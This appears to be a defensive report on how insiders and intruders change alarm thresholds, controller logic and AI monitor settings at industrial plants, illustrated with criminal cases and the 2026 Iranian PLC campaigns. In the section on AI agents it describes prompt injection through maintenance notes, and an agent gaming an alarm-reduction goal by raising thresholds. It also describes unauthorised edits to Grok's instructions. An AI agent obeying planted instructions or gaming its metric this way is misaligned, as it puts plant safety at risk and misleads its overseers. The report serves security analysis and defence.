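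If the plant's list of controlled settings does not extend beyond the alarm system, control engineers will not learn through their own procedure that a threshold in the AI model has changed. A supplier that hosts the model may also update the software for all its customers at once, under a contract that does not require it to tell them about a new threshold.

Plant staff can also change a threshold's effect without the data team knowing. A technician who replaces the temperature probe with one of a different range follows the plant's procedure exactly, but the procedure may not include notifying the data team. The monitor's scores then shift, so the decision threshold corresponds to different process conditions even though nobody has edited it.

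Control engineers have a weaker claim to approve changes to a monitoring model the further it runs from the controller. CISA describes some modern controllers as running small, pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies locally. These models sit on equipment that control engineers already manage, so the plant's procedure will probably cover changes to them. CISA places other models in site-wide systems that analyse historian data, and says large language models typically run on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

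Published evidence for this gap is thin, and most of it is indirect. Of the utilities in Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 44% reported limited or no cooperation between IT staff, who run the office networks, and OT staff, and 43% called divided ownership between the two a major challenge to adopting AI. Across all sectors, 43% reported limited or no cooperation, according to TechInformed. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) drew on more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries and presents results for companies with annual revenues above $100 million, so it provides little evidence about small plants. Cisco also sells the networks that connect IT and OT.

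A more serious limit is that Cisco's figures concern IT staff rather than data scientists, and poor cooperation rather than unapproved threshold changes. They make the gap plausible but don't measure it. Christopher's survey gives similar support by listing unclear ownership between IT and OT among the obstacles to secure remote access. It also found that only 13% of respondents had fully included cloud systems in their security monitoring, while 17% used no cloud services. If a supplier keeps the model in the cloud, many plants would have trouble seeing a change to it.

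The evidence may be thin partly because few companies have made much progress with such systems. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey, sponsored by two security suppliers, in which almost 88% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for OT security but only 7.9% had deployed it for several functions. These tools look for intruders rather than process faults such as blocked cooling lines, but someone still has to choose when they raise an alert.

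### AI agents as account holders

Plants have traditionally given permissions to people or to programs that do the same thing every time. AI agents fit neither description; CISA defines them as software that can process data, make decisions and initiate actions autonomously. An agent that can only read alarm records may give bad advice, but one that can also write to the alarm system can change a reactor's alarm threshold, just as a control engineer can.

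The plant therefore has to decide whose account the agent uses. If the agent uses an engineer's login, the log attributes its changes to the engineer, which creates the same problem as a shared password. A separate account avoids this but identifies only the agent. To find out why a threshold changed, the plant also needs to know who gave the agent the task, what they asked for and which version of the model was running. CISA cautions that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulations require one.

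An agent can also misuse a legitimate right without anyone intending harm. If an engineer asks it to reduce nuisance alarms and judges it by the number that remain, raising thresholds is an easy way to succeed. A human engineer might do the same, but would be unlikely to change 300 alarms in a minute. CISA points out that developers usually build some randomness into large language models. The same request can therefore produce a different edit the next time, so testing the agent beforehand gives limited assurance.

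Another route is prompt injection, which CISA names as a risk specific to AI systems and which has no close equivalent among human staff. An attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a maintenance note or a supplier's document, and the agent treats them as part of its task. A person with no right to change any threshold could thus get an account that has the right to make the change. The usual identity checks detect nothing wrong because the login is genuine and the session has not been stolen.

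An agent's account also needs to be closed when the agent's work ends. When a pilot project finishes and its team moves on, the account may keep its rights because no personnel department tells the administrator to close it, as it would for a departing employee. Each account should have a named owner who can answer for its changes and must hand it over before leaving.

Not every agent with write access is dangerous. Yokogawa's agents at the Fadhili gas plant act through the existing control system, and the plant's safety functions remain in force. CISA recommends error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. For the reactor, that could mean letting an agent adjust cooling within an approved range while giving it no write access to the alarm threshold, the trip point or the AI monitor's configuration. These limits have to be enforced technically, because prompt injection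 can add instructions that conflict with an instruction not to touch the alarms.

### How often inspectors find the routes open

The most direct evidence comes from US drinking-water systems, which are often small and short of specialist staff. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Enforcement Alert* (2024) reports that inspectors found systems that had never changed default passwords, used a single login for all staff or had failed to remove former employees' access. These weaknesses fall under two of the routes in the table, a former employee's access and shared or default passwords. The inspectors saw them on site rather than relying on what managers told them, but the agency says only that "some" systems had them.

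According to the alert, more than 70% of the systems inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act. Under that section, systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and prepare emergency plans, and the violations included missing parts of those documents. A system's plan can be incomplete whether or not its passwords are strong, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% had open accounts.

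The Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General sent a survey to 507 contacts at community water systems for *A Performance Audit of Drinking Water Cybersecurity* (2026). About 23% responded, giving 116 or 117 answers to each question for which the audit reports a count. Specialists from a state education and telehealth network then assessed five systems. At least three of the five could improve their multifactor login, network configuration, firewall settings and handling of known software weaknesses.

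Weak multifactor login makes it easier to change a threshold with a stolen password, and a poorly divided network lets someone who enters through an office computer reach the controllers. But five systems are too few to estimate how common these weaknesses are across the state. The survey covers many more systems, but more than three-quarters of the contacts did not answer, and those who did were describing their own work. Systems with nobody to look after security may also have had nobody to fill in the form, in which case security is worse than the survey suggests.

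In the survey, about 44% of respondents could monitor or control their chemical feed through OT, and 86% could do so for their pumps. In the past ten years, one Utah system put too much of a chemical into its water. No attack caused this, but the auditors concluded that an attacker could, under certain circumstances, have exploited the system's design, which allowed remote control of dosing.

The auditors attribute many of the weaknesses to poor governance, and only 38% of respondents regularly briefed their governing board or council on cybersecurity. Respondents often cited a lack of staff and money. Both can be true, because a board that isn't told about open accounts is unlikely to fund closing them.

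In response, Utah's Department of Environmental Quality planned to require that employees lose access promptly when their employment ends. A bill by Representative Colin Jack, as summarised by the Better Utah Institute, included the same requirement. The department's wording refers to employees, so a plant could comply and still leave a former contractor or supplier with access. Removing individual accounts promptly also achieves little where the whole staff shares one password.

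Data on industrial companies outside the water sector come mainly from surveys, the best known of which is the SANS Institute's. Its 2026 edition polled 696 practitioners, and some 34% reported an OT incident in the past year, up from 22% in 2025 (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). The sample more than doubled, so part of the increase may come from a different mix of respondents. Neither Muncaster nor Zorz (2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*) gives a response rate, and people who have had an incident may be more willing to answer.

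The most frequently cited incident types in 2026 were ransomware and the compromise of "shared IT/OT" credentials and identities, at 31% each. The second category probably refers to logins that work on both the office and plant networks, which fits the stolen-administrator route better than the shared-password route, where a whole shift uses one password. Suppliers also remain a weak point, since Muncaster reports that only 20% of respondents had a fully working programme for managing third-party risk.

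In the 2025 survey, half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. This figure is imprecise because only 22% of the 330 respondents, or about 73 organisations, reported an incident, and half of that is about 36. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

A survey can count only the incidents that somebody noticed, so it would miss a threshold that somebody raised quietly if no fault has yet exposed the change. In 2025, 49% of respondents had detection tools specific to OT. Only 10% reported full coverage at the level of operator displays and supervisory control, where a change to an alarm threshold would often be made. In 2026, organisations detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, compared with 49% a year earlier.

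Survey answers also depend on who is asked. Zorz reports that every security leader in the 2026 SANS survey expected their plants to keep running if the office network were fully compromised, with 62% relying temporarily on manual controls. Among the practitioners, only 15% said they could run critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The leaders were a smaller sample, and the practitioners would have to do the work. Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has …*, a press release from a security supplier, gives a much higher incident rate than SANS. The 2,000 business and technology leaders in its survey were asked about attacks that affected "operational environments", which may cover more than incidents in control systems.

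Neither SANS survey shows how often the culprit is an insider. The 2025 questionnaire offered "insider misuse or error" as a single answer, so a saboteur who enters 170 °C is counted in the same category as an engineer who enters it by mistake instead of 162 °C.

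## Cases in which employees, contractors or former staff changed settings

Criminal cases are more informative about what insiders do to a plant's settings than surveys that count misuse and error together, because prosecutors have to establish who had access, what that person did and what damage followed. The three cases closest to threshold changes concern sewage alarms in Australia, a leak detector off California and a paper mill in Louisiana. Only the Australian case has a detailed public account of what happened to the alarms.

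### The sewage alarms of Maroochy Shire

In 2000 the council of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, controlled 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. A small computer at each station started and stopped the pumps on instruction and sent alarms to a central computer. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had installed the system, and its employee Vitek Boden had supervised the work on site for about two years. He resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement with the company, and in January 2000 the council rejected his job application.

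Soon afterwards, pumps stopped when they should have been running, stations lost contact with the central computer and alarms failed to reach it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system had never had more than three or four faults a day until then. The council suspected the installation because the system was new. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the shire's sewage system, noticed that the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself.

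At first the system kept no log, so nobody could see where the changes came from. In February Hunter Watertech began recording all the radio traffic. Its investigator, Mr Yager, traced the harmful messages to a device using the number of pumping station 14. He went to the real station 14, found it working properly with no sign of tampering, and renumbered it as station 3, so that any further message from "station 14" would be false. Such messages arrived on 16 March, and when Yager blocked them the intruder switched to another station's number.

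The council now knew it had an intruder but still could not keep control of the pumps. Technicians drove from station to station to run them by hand. On 26 March one station overflowed, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain before reaching a tidal canal.

The intruder disabled the alarms at four stations on the evening of 23 April, four weeks after the overflow, so this could not have hidden it. Some alarms had also failed to reach the central computer during the earlier faults, but Idaho National Laboratory attributes the spill to the loss of control over the pumps, which the field crews could not make up for. Neither study reports any spill caused by the disabled alarms. Police stopped Boden's car at about 10 that night, roughly an hour after the intrusion ended. Abrams and Weiss first describe this as a lucky traffic stop, but in their detailed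 account he was already under surveillance.

Police found a radio, a laptop and a pumping-station computer in the car. The computer belonged to Hunter Watertech and identified itself as station 4, as the intruder had done that evening. The laptop's start-up and shut-down times matched the times of the attacks in Yager's log. Boden said everything in the car was his, and later wrote to the police asking for it back.

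At his trial he argued that malfunctions or staff errors could explain some of the messages, and pointed to identical ones sent from other station numbers on the same day. Two engineers testified that maintenance staff had sent the identical messages while trying to repair the damage. The log recorded a station number, which both the intruder and the repair crew could set, so the prosecution needed the laptop and the engineers' testimony to connect the messages to a person.

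The court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. Queensland Judgments, a database of court decisions, lists 27 counts of misusing a restricted computer, one of serious environmental harm and two of stealing. Abrams and Weiss say his appeal failed, but in May 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions while leaving the sentence in place. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003. The council had spent A$176,000 on repairs, clean-up and security, and Hunter Watertech had spent more than A$500,000. The number of faults did not return to normal until October 2000.

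Maroochy had no AI monitor, but the delay in recognising the sabotage is relevant to plants that have one. Owners expect odd behaviour from a newly installed monitor, so they could mistake a raised decision threshold for poor tuning, much as the council blamed the installation. Witnesses also said the intruder probably knew the system better than the council's technical staff. Many plants will depend just as heavily on their AI monitor's supplier to tell them whether a setting is wrong.

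### A leak detector and a paper mill

Mario Azar, an IT consultant, helped set up a computer system that linked Pacific Energy Resources' offices in Long Beach, California, with its offshore oil platforms and detected leaks. He left in May 2008 after the company declined to hire him permanently. Prosecutors said he set about disabling the system as soon as he had received his last pay cheque, according to SC Media's *Disgruntled SCADA consultant pleads guilty*. Computerwoche's *Contractor pleads guilty to SCADA tampering* reports that he had several user accounts on the company's systems. When someone has several accounts, a company can more easily close one and miss another.

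A federal grand jury charged Azar in March 2009 with impairing the "integrity and availability of data", according to the indictment quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Upland Man Indicted for Allegedly Damaging Computer Systems* (2009). A spokesman for the prosecutors said in *Hacker Disabled Offshore Oil Platforms' Leak-Detection System* that leak detection for three platforms had been inoperable for a time. Azar pleaded guilty that September to an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years.

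No oil leaked during the outage, and the damage came to thousands of dollars. That low figure is a poor measure of the danger, because a disabled leak detector costs almost nothing until there is a leak. None of these accounts mentions a changed threshold. A threshold change might have been harder to notice, since staff soon realise when a system is offline, but a detector with a loosened threshold keeps reporting that there is no leak.

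Brian Johnson was an IT specialist and systems administrator at the Georgia-Pacific paper mill in Port Hudson, Louisiana, until the company dismissed him on 14 February 2014 and had him escorted from the site. An FBI agent alleged that somebody attacked the company's systems a few hours later from a computer address assigned to Johnson. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Charged With Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2015) describes multiple system failures over the next several days. FBI agents searched his home on 27 February and saw a live connection to Georgia-Pacific on his screen. His computer also held logs of that day's intrusion.

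Johnson pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted the intrusion of 27 February. At sentencing in February 2017, the judge found that he had broken in repeatedly since the day of his dismissal. He received 34 months in prison and had to pay Georgia-Pacific $1,134,828, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Sentenced to Prison*.

It is less clear what he changed. The Department of Justice refers only to "code and commands" that damaged the mill's operations. An undated opinion column, SecurityWeek's *ICS Networks Not Immune To Insider Threats*, adds, without giving a source, that nobody had revoked his remote access, that he altered the industrial control systems and that the loss was in lost or spoiled products. The case is therefore strong evidence that a dismissed administrator can do expensive damage from home, though it offers little evidence about thresholds.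 Azar and Johnson both pleaded guilty, so no trial examined the technical details in public as Boden's had.

An administrator with similar access today could probably also edit an AI monitor's configuration file, which would take no knowledge of papermaking.

### Oldsmar: an intruder or a typing error

On 5 February 2021, the setpoint for sodium hydroxide at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The plant uses this caustic chemical, also called lye, to control the water's acidity. An operator saw the change and reversed it immediately. It is still uncertain who entered the new value.

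*Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021) describes two remote connections to the plant. The first, at 8:00 a.m., worried nobody because supervisors often checked the plant remotely. During the second, at 1:30 p.m., the operator watched a remote user open the chemical controls and raise the dose. The sheriff called this an attack, and for two years the incident came up regularly at congressional hearings on cybersecurity, as CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* recounts.

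In March 2023, Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the water supply incident, called it a "non-event". Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reports his claim that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and thought the operator had probably caused the change himself by "banging on his keyboard". The FBI told the Tampa Bay Times only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, and it did not blame the operator (*Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says*, 2023).

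Braithwaite was repeating what he said FBI officials had told him, and investigators had criticised security at the plant he had been responsible for. The sheriff's office still described the case as open in April 2023 and released no records. CISA's official advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, now gives both versions in its first paragraph, which begins by stating that unidentified actors gained unauthorised access and ends by stating that the FBI could not confirm an intrusion.

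The number looks like a typing error. WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, raised that possibility in an early analysis quoted by CyberScoop. Somebody may have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Typing 111 in front of the two zeros gives 11,100, the value in most accounts, and typing 110 gives 11,000, the value in CyberScoop's. An intruder who wanted to poison the water could have chosen any large number, so the match favours an error. WaterISAC suggested that an authorised person had made it, possibly over a remote connection. That person need not have been the operator.

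With better records, investigators could have told these explanations apart:

| Record | If an intruder did it | If a colleague mistyped remotely | If the operator mistyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access log with individual accounts | A session at 1:30 p.m. that no employee can account for | A session under the colleague's name | No session that explains the change |
| Firewall log | A connection from an unfamiliar address | A connection from the colleague's usual address | No connection that explains the change |
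| Log of entries on the control screen | A value entered through the remote session | A value entered through the remote session | A value entered at the plant |
| Setpoint history | 100 to 11,100 | 100 to 11,100 | 100 to 11,100 |

The setpoint history, the most basic of these records, is identical in all three cases and would show when the value changed but not who changed it. Oldsmar was poorly equipped to provide the other records. All the computers used the same password for remote access and appeared to have no firewall, according to EPA's *Joint Agencies Cyber Security Report*. The operator's observation could not show who made the change either. He was viewing a shared desktop, as Snopes' *Was a Florida Water Treatment Plant Hacked?* (2021) notes, and a remote user's entry there can look the same as a local one.

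An error now seems the more likely explanation, mainly because of the number. The FBI's failure to confirm an intrusion is weaker evidence of an error than it seems, because an intruder at a plant with one shared password and no firewall might have left few traces.

Whoever changed the setpoint did not change the alarms. Braithwaite told KPBS (2021) that the plant had alarms throughout for pH, which lye would have altered, and officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach any customer. An insider who also raised the pH alarm thresholds would have removed part of that protection.

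The operator noticed the change because the number was on his screen. If a data scientist types 8 instead of 0.8 as an AI monitor's decision threshold, on a scale that ends at 1, the monitor will stop reporting faults, and the operators may have no screen that shows the threshold.

### Misused access that left thresholds alone

Other people with inside knowledge acted more conspicuously. A former employee of the Post Rock water district in Kansas logged in remotely in 2019, shut down the processes that clean and disinfect the water, and later pleaded guilty. US prosecutors accused a contractor's former employee of remotely uninstalling the main control software of the water plant at Discovery Bay, California, in 2021, after he had resigned. Topping (2026) reports in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* that Daniel Rhyne, an engineer at the industrial gas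 supplier, received 32 months in prison in September 2026 for locking administrators out of its network and demanding 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000.

All three cases involved the loss of something staff would soon miss, such as disinfection, control software or their own logins. An extortionist also has to reveal what he has done before he can be paid. Staff would get no such warning if someone quietly raised an alarm threshold.

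### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

A clear example of an unauthorised change to a deployed AI involves a chatbot rather than an industrial process. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, follows written instructions that apply to all its conversations. In February 2025, users discovered that these included one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without asking for approval.

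In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had modified Grok's instructions without authorisation and circumvented its review process. The company promised to publish the instructions, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

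These are xAI's own explanations, and the company has a reason to blame an individual rather than its policies. Still, the parallel with a plant is close. Grok's instructions resemble the configuration file of an AI monitor because a short edit changes how the system behaves without retraining. xAI required a review, but its software evidently did not enforce one. A plant has the same weakness if its procedure requires approval for a new decision threshold but its software accepts the edit from anyone with access to the file.

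A raised decision threshold at a plant would be much harder to discover than the change to Grok. Grok's strange replies were public, and users noticed them within a day, whereas the plant's operators would see nothing strange. Few plants would want to publish their settings as xAI did, but displaying the current decision threshold in the control room would let operators notice a change.

### Whether insiders have altered an AI monitor's threshold

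No insider in these cases is known to have altered the decision threshold of an AI monitor in a plant. MITRE's catalogue entry on altered alarm settings gives two examples, Maroochy and an Iranian campaign against water systems in 2026, and does not mention an AI monitor in either. This omission is weak evidence that no such case has occurred. The entry's list of targeted equipment ranges from controllers to operators' displays but has no category for AI monitors, so such a case might not appear there.

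Unauthorised threshold changes by insiders may be rare. AI monitors are fairly new to plants, and few employees attempt sabotage. Raising a threshold is also a slow way to do damage. Boden could stop pumps on the night he chose, whereas an insider who raised the threshold on a reactor's monitor might wait months for a cooling line to block.

Unauthorised threshold changes may go undetected, since a higher threshold at first looks like an improvement. When the monitor on a cooling line eventually misses a blockage, investigators will start with the line itself. If they do examine the monitor, a threshold of 0.9 looks like an ordinary tuning decision, and they would have trouble showing otherwise without a record of the approved value and the reason for it.

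A company that discovers such a change has little reason to publicise it. It can discipline the data scientist and restore the threshold without telling anyone. Even after a conviction, the public may learn little. Topping notes that federal prosecutors have not named Messer in their announcements, and that public records do not show whether the attack interrupted gas production.

Much of the gap in the public record probably exists because AI monitors are still spreading and insiders have rarely changed their settings. Poor detection is the more worrying explanation, because the record would then look much the same whether insiders made such changes once a decade or every week.

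### What prosecuted cases cannot show

Prosecutions include only people who were caught, and some kinds of change are much easier to catch than others. Suppose insiders make 100 harmful changes, of which 10 stop equipment at once and 90 quietly loosen an alarm. If investigators trace eight of the 10 and two of the 90, then 80% of the known cases involve stopped equipment, although these were only 10% of all the changes. Anyone who planned a plant's defences from the known cases would prepare mainly for the rarer kind of change.

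The law narrows the sample further. Johnson's offence required damage of more than $5,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Convicted of Hacking into Industrial Facility Computer System* (2016). An engineer who raises the reactor's alarm threshold from 160 °C to 170 °C may cause no measurable loss for years, or none at all if the plant finds the change in time. Collections of incidents have similar limits. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) covers only malicious incidents that were documented and disclosed, so it excludes honest mistakes and undiscovered sabotage.

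Boden and Johnson were also easier to catch because they persisted. Boden drove around the shire at least 46 times and had the equipment in his car when police stopped him. Johnson was still connected to the mill's network 13 days after his dismissal. Someone who changed one threshold and never logged in again would have left investigators far less evidence. The time it took to identify Boden and Johnson is therefore a poor guide to how long a single inconspicuous change would last.

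Boden, Azar and Johnson had all left their jobs, as had the people accused at Post Rock and Discovery Bay. This does not show that former staff are the main danger, because offences by former staff are easier to prove. A former employee is not authorised to use the system at all, so a record of the login is strong evidence of the offence. With a current employee, prosecutors have to show that a particular change lacked approval and that the person meant to cause harm, rather than to quiet a nuisance alarm.

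## Intrusions that used engineering access to disable alarms

Vitek Boden knew Maroochy's sewage system because he had supervised its installation. The intruders who altered industrial controllers across the United States in 2026 had no known connection with the plants they attacked, but they gained an engineer's control over the alarms by using the software engineers use to program the controllers.

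### Safe limits overridden while the process kept running

The main account of this campaign is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that seven US government bodies, including the FBI and CISA, published on 7 April and updated on 22 July. The intruders had been disrupting PLCs in local government, water and energy since at least March. The PLCs were misconfigured and open to the internet. The intruders connected to them from rented servers, using programming software from the controllers' manufacturers, including Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens.

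At one victim's site, the intruders loaded a replacement project file into a controller. The file kept the logic that operated downstream equipment but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. In the hypothetical reactor, such a file would still run the pumps and move the cooling valve, so staff who checked the equipment would find it working. But the file might override the instruction to reduce the feed when the temperature rises.

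The advisory also reports that changes to project files disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without operators knowing. The intruders altered the data on operators' displays as well. IOActive (2026), a security consultancy, treats the overridden limits and disabled alarms as one case. The FBI, CISA and other agencies report them separately and do not say they happened at the same plant. It is therefore uncertain whether any plant lost its safe limits, alarms and accurate readings together, which would be much more dangerous than losing one of them.

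Raising the reactor's alarm threshold from 160 °C to 170 °C delays the alarm until 170 °C, whereas disabling the alarm logic stops it from sounding at all. As with a suppressed alarm, the stored threshold may still be correct, but comparing the whole running program with known-good logic, as the advisory recommends, would reveal the change.

The intruders also modified reusable blocks of logic. If 40 alarms depend on the same block, one edit can affect all 40 without changing any individual alarm's settings.

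The campaign caused operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases. The agencies do not report how many plants lost alarms, for how long, or what the falsified displays showed. Their advisory draws on FBI analysis and work with the victims, so it is good evidence that intruders have disabled alarms in this way, but it gives no basis for estimating how often they have done so.

The intruders copied project files to their own servers, and some of the stolen material may still be useful to them. Such files give an outsider some of the knowledge that Boden gained in two years on site.

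### The truck driver at Sage Water Resources

In June, Sage Water Resources (2026) announced a similar incident at its salt water disposal facility in Duchesne, Utah, where it had found unauthorised activity on a controller on 15 March. An analysis with federal investigators confirmed that someone had maliciously changed the controller's logic. The company credits "an early morning truck driver" and its operations team with catching the change before it caused physical or environmental damage.

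Sage does not explain what the driver noticed, and its announcement does not mention alarms. The date and industry fit the federal advisory, but neither document identifies Sage as the victim with the replacement project file.

The announcement is a press release, and much of it is praise for the company's recovery. The detail about the truck driver is the most believable part, because a company trying to impress its customers would more likely have credited its own monitoring. A driver at the site can see or hear things that do not pass through the controller, such as an overfull tank or a silent pump. But Sage was also lucky, because checking the controller was not the driver's job.

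### From slogans on screens to safety controls

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens' product security team on *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). The paper attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and describes the group's move from defacing operators' displays to manipulating safety controls. The targets were water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom.

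The defacements date from November 2023, when the group attacked Israeli-made controllers and left an image that began "You have been hacked, down with Israel", according to the FBI. The message made the attack obvious, and the group compromised at least 75 devices. The federal advisory reports that the attackers also replaced the valid logic in controllers with their own, so the change since then is less abrupt than Unit 42's contrast suggests.

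IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of Unit 42's research, reports that the group spent 18 months preparing for the later campaign by building and rotating more than 65 rented servers with commercial engineering software. Unit 42 thinks the intruders probably connected through standard software of this kind. If so, their traffic could resemble authorised engineering work.

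According to IntelFusions, Unit 42 cites CISA for the finding that the intruders degraded alarms, so its report does not independently confirm that finding. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) points out that Unit 42 also does not report that the attacks made any water unsafe.

### The water systems that were locked out in July

A separate wave of attacks began in late July. Within days, water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so the utilities could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some systems flooded and others lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into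 the pipes.

The notice does not name the affected states. *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, by the security supplier Tenable, lists Minnesota and Michigan among them and cites an ABC News report of attacks in at least 12 states.

Staff discover a lockout when their password fails or a station disappears from the display, and they can then send someone to run the pumps by hand. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly an intrusion affected a utility. If an intruder disables an alarm instead, the password still works and the pumps still run. Staff lose the warning time and have no reason to send anyone until the process goes wrong.

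The same difference affects what the public learns. Utilities in seven states reported lockouts within three days of the first incidents. The federal agencies added their account of the replacement project file only in July, although the campaign had begun by March. The time needed to investigate may explain part of that delay, but the public record of intrusions, like that of criminal cases, probably over-represents the conspicuous ones.

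A lockout can also distract staff from less obvious changes to the controllers. At least one organisation in the July wave found modified project files after staff noticed differences in the logic at several sites. A utility that only reset its passwords and addresses would regain access to controllers whose alarms might no longer work. The FBI and EPA therefore advise utilities to review the running project files and to check backups for malicious logic before restoring them.

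### Freezers that warmed overnight in France

The incident closest to an unauthorised threshold change occurred on the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, when attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), an official French report, says that the attackers set the defrosting temperatures high. Freezers defrost by briefly warming the coils where ice collects. The new settings spoiled large amounts of food and started fires in at least 15 cases.

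According to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), a summary of Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire*, the attackers also changed the alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff would not notice for hours. This second-hand account is weaker evidence than the official report on the defrost settings.

Such a change could delay an alarm by hours. Suppose a freezer normally runs at −20 °C, has an alarm threshold of −15 °C and warms by 3 °C an hour once an attack begins. The alarm would sound after an hour and 40 minutes. If the attacker had raised the threshold to 0 °C, it would sound after six hours and 40 minutes, when the food would be starting to thaw.

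The attackers in France created a fault by changing the temperature settings, rather than waiting for one to occur. The changed thresholds would only have needed to delay the response until morning. Changing thresholds in this way is a quick way to make another attack worse.

*France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that a second wave in early November reached at least 11 European countries. The wave also hit three sites of France's national blood service. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026) describes changes to temperature settings and defrost cycles across the two waves. A supermarket freezer is simpler than a chemical plant, but its controller also stores setpoints and alarm thresholds, and someone who can edit the setpoints can often edit the thresholds too.

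### How firmly the attacks are attributed to Iran

France has made the most specific accusation. CERT-FR attributes the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a Revolutionary Guards cyber unit that uses several names, including CyberAv3ngers. According to Martin, the evidence includes Farsi text, tools and servers that the attackers had used to scout other industrial equipment. Martin notes that the French report does not cover the November wave. Iran routinely denies such attacks and had not responded by that evening.

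The FBI, CISA and other agencies blame an "Iranian-affiliated" group for the controller campaign that began by March, and suggest that the group was probably responding to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. They mention CyberAv3ngers only in connection with similar earlier attacks, but Unit 42 names CyberAv3ngers as the group behind this campaign.

The two accounts concern the same campaign. Of the 23 server addresses that ThreatRoundup reproduces from Unit 42's report, 18 also appear in the federal advisory. But Unit 42 may have started from the government's list, so the overlap does not independently confirm who rented the servers. CERT-FR adds that Shahid Kaveh claimed responsibility for sabotaging industrial equipment in a campaign against Israeli and American interests in March and April, but groups like this have reason to exaggerate.

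Sage Water Resources blames a "nation-state" without saying which.

Attribution is least certain for the July lockouts. The FBI and EPA named no perpetrator in their notice of 30 July. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) called the attacks Iranian on 18 August. Two days later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) said only that Iran-linked groups were suspected. By December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) attributed the earlier attacks on water utilities to the group in Unit 42's report.

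The timing and the targets make Iranian involvement in July plausible. If the same group was responsible, it already knew how to disable alarms, which is another reason for the affected utilities to check their control logic.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Falsified readings and attacks on safety equipment both predate this campaign. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while showing operators readings recorded during normal running. It also infected the engineers' programming software, so engineers who inspected a controller's logic would not see the added code. Comparing a controller with known-good logic can therefore miss a change if the computer used for the comparison is infected.

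In 2017, intruders used an engineering workstation to reach the safety system controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They installed malicious software, now called Triton, that could have let them disable emergency shutdowns. Something went wrong and the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. If the software had worked as presumably intended, the plant could have kept running with no working safety system to back up its alarms.

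Both attacks required specialised software and detailed knowledge of the target plant. The 2026 intruders achieved some of the same effects with commercial engineering software, because the controllers were exposed to the internet. They needed less skill than Stuxnet's developers and could attack many more plants.

### Why the changes can look like maintenance

An intruder can disable an alarm with the same manufacturer's programming software that an engineer uses to correct the logic of a pump. In both cases the controller receives a new project file, so a log that records only "new file loaded" will contain the same entry. Security software that searches for known malicious programs will not detect the intrusion either, because the programming software is legitimate.

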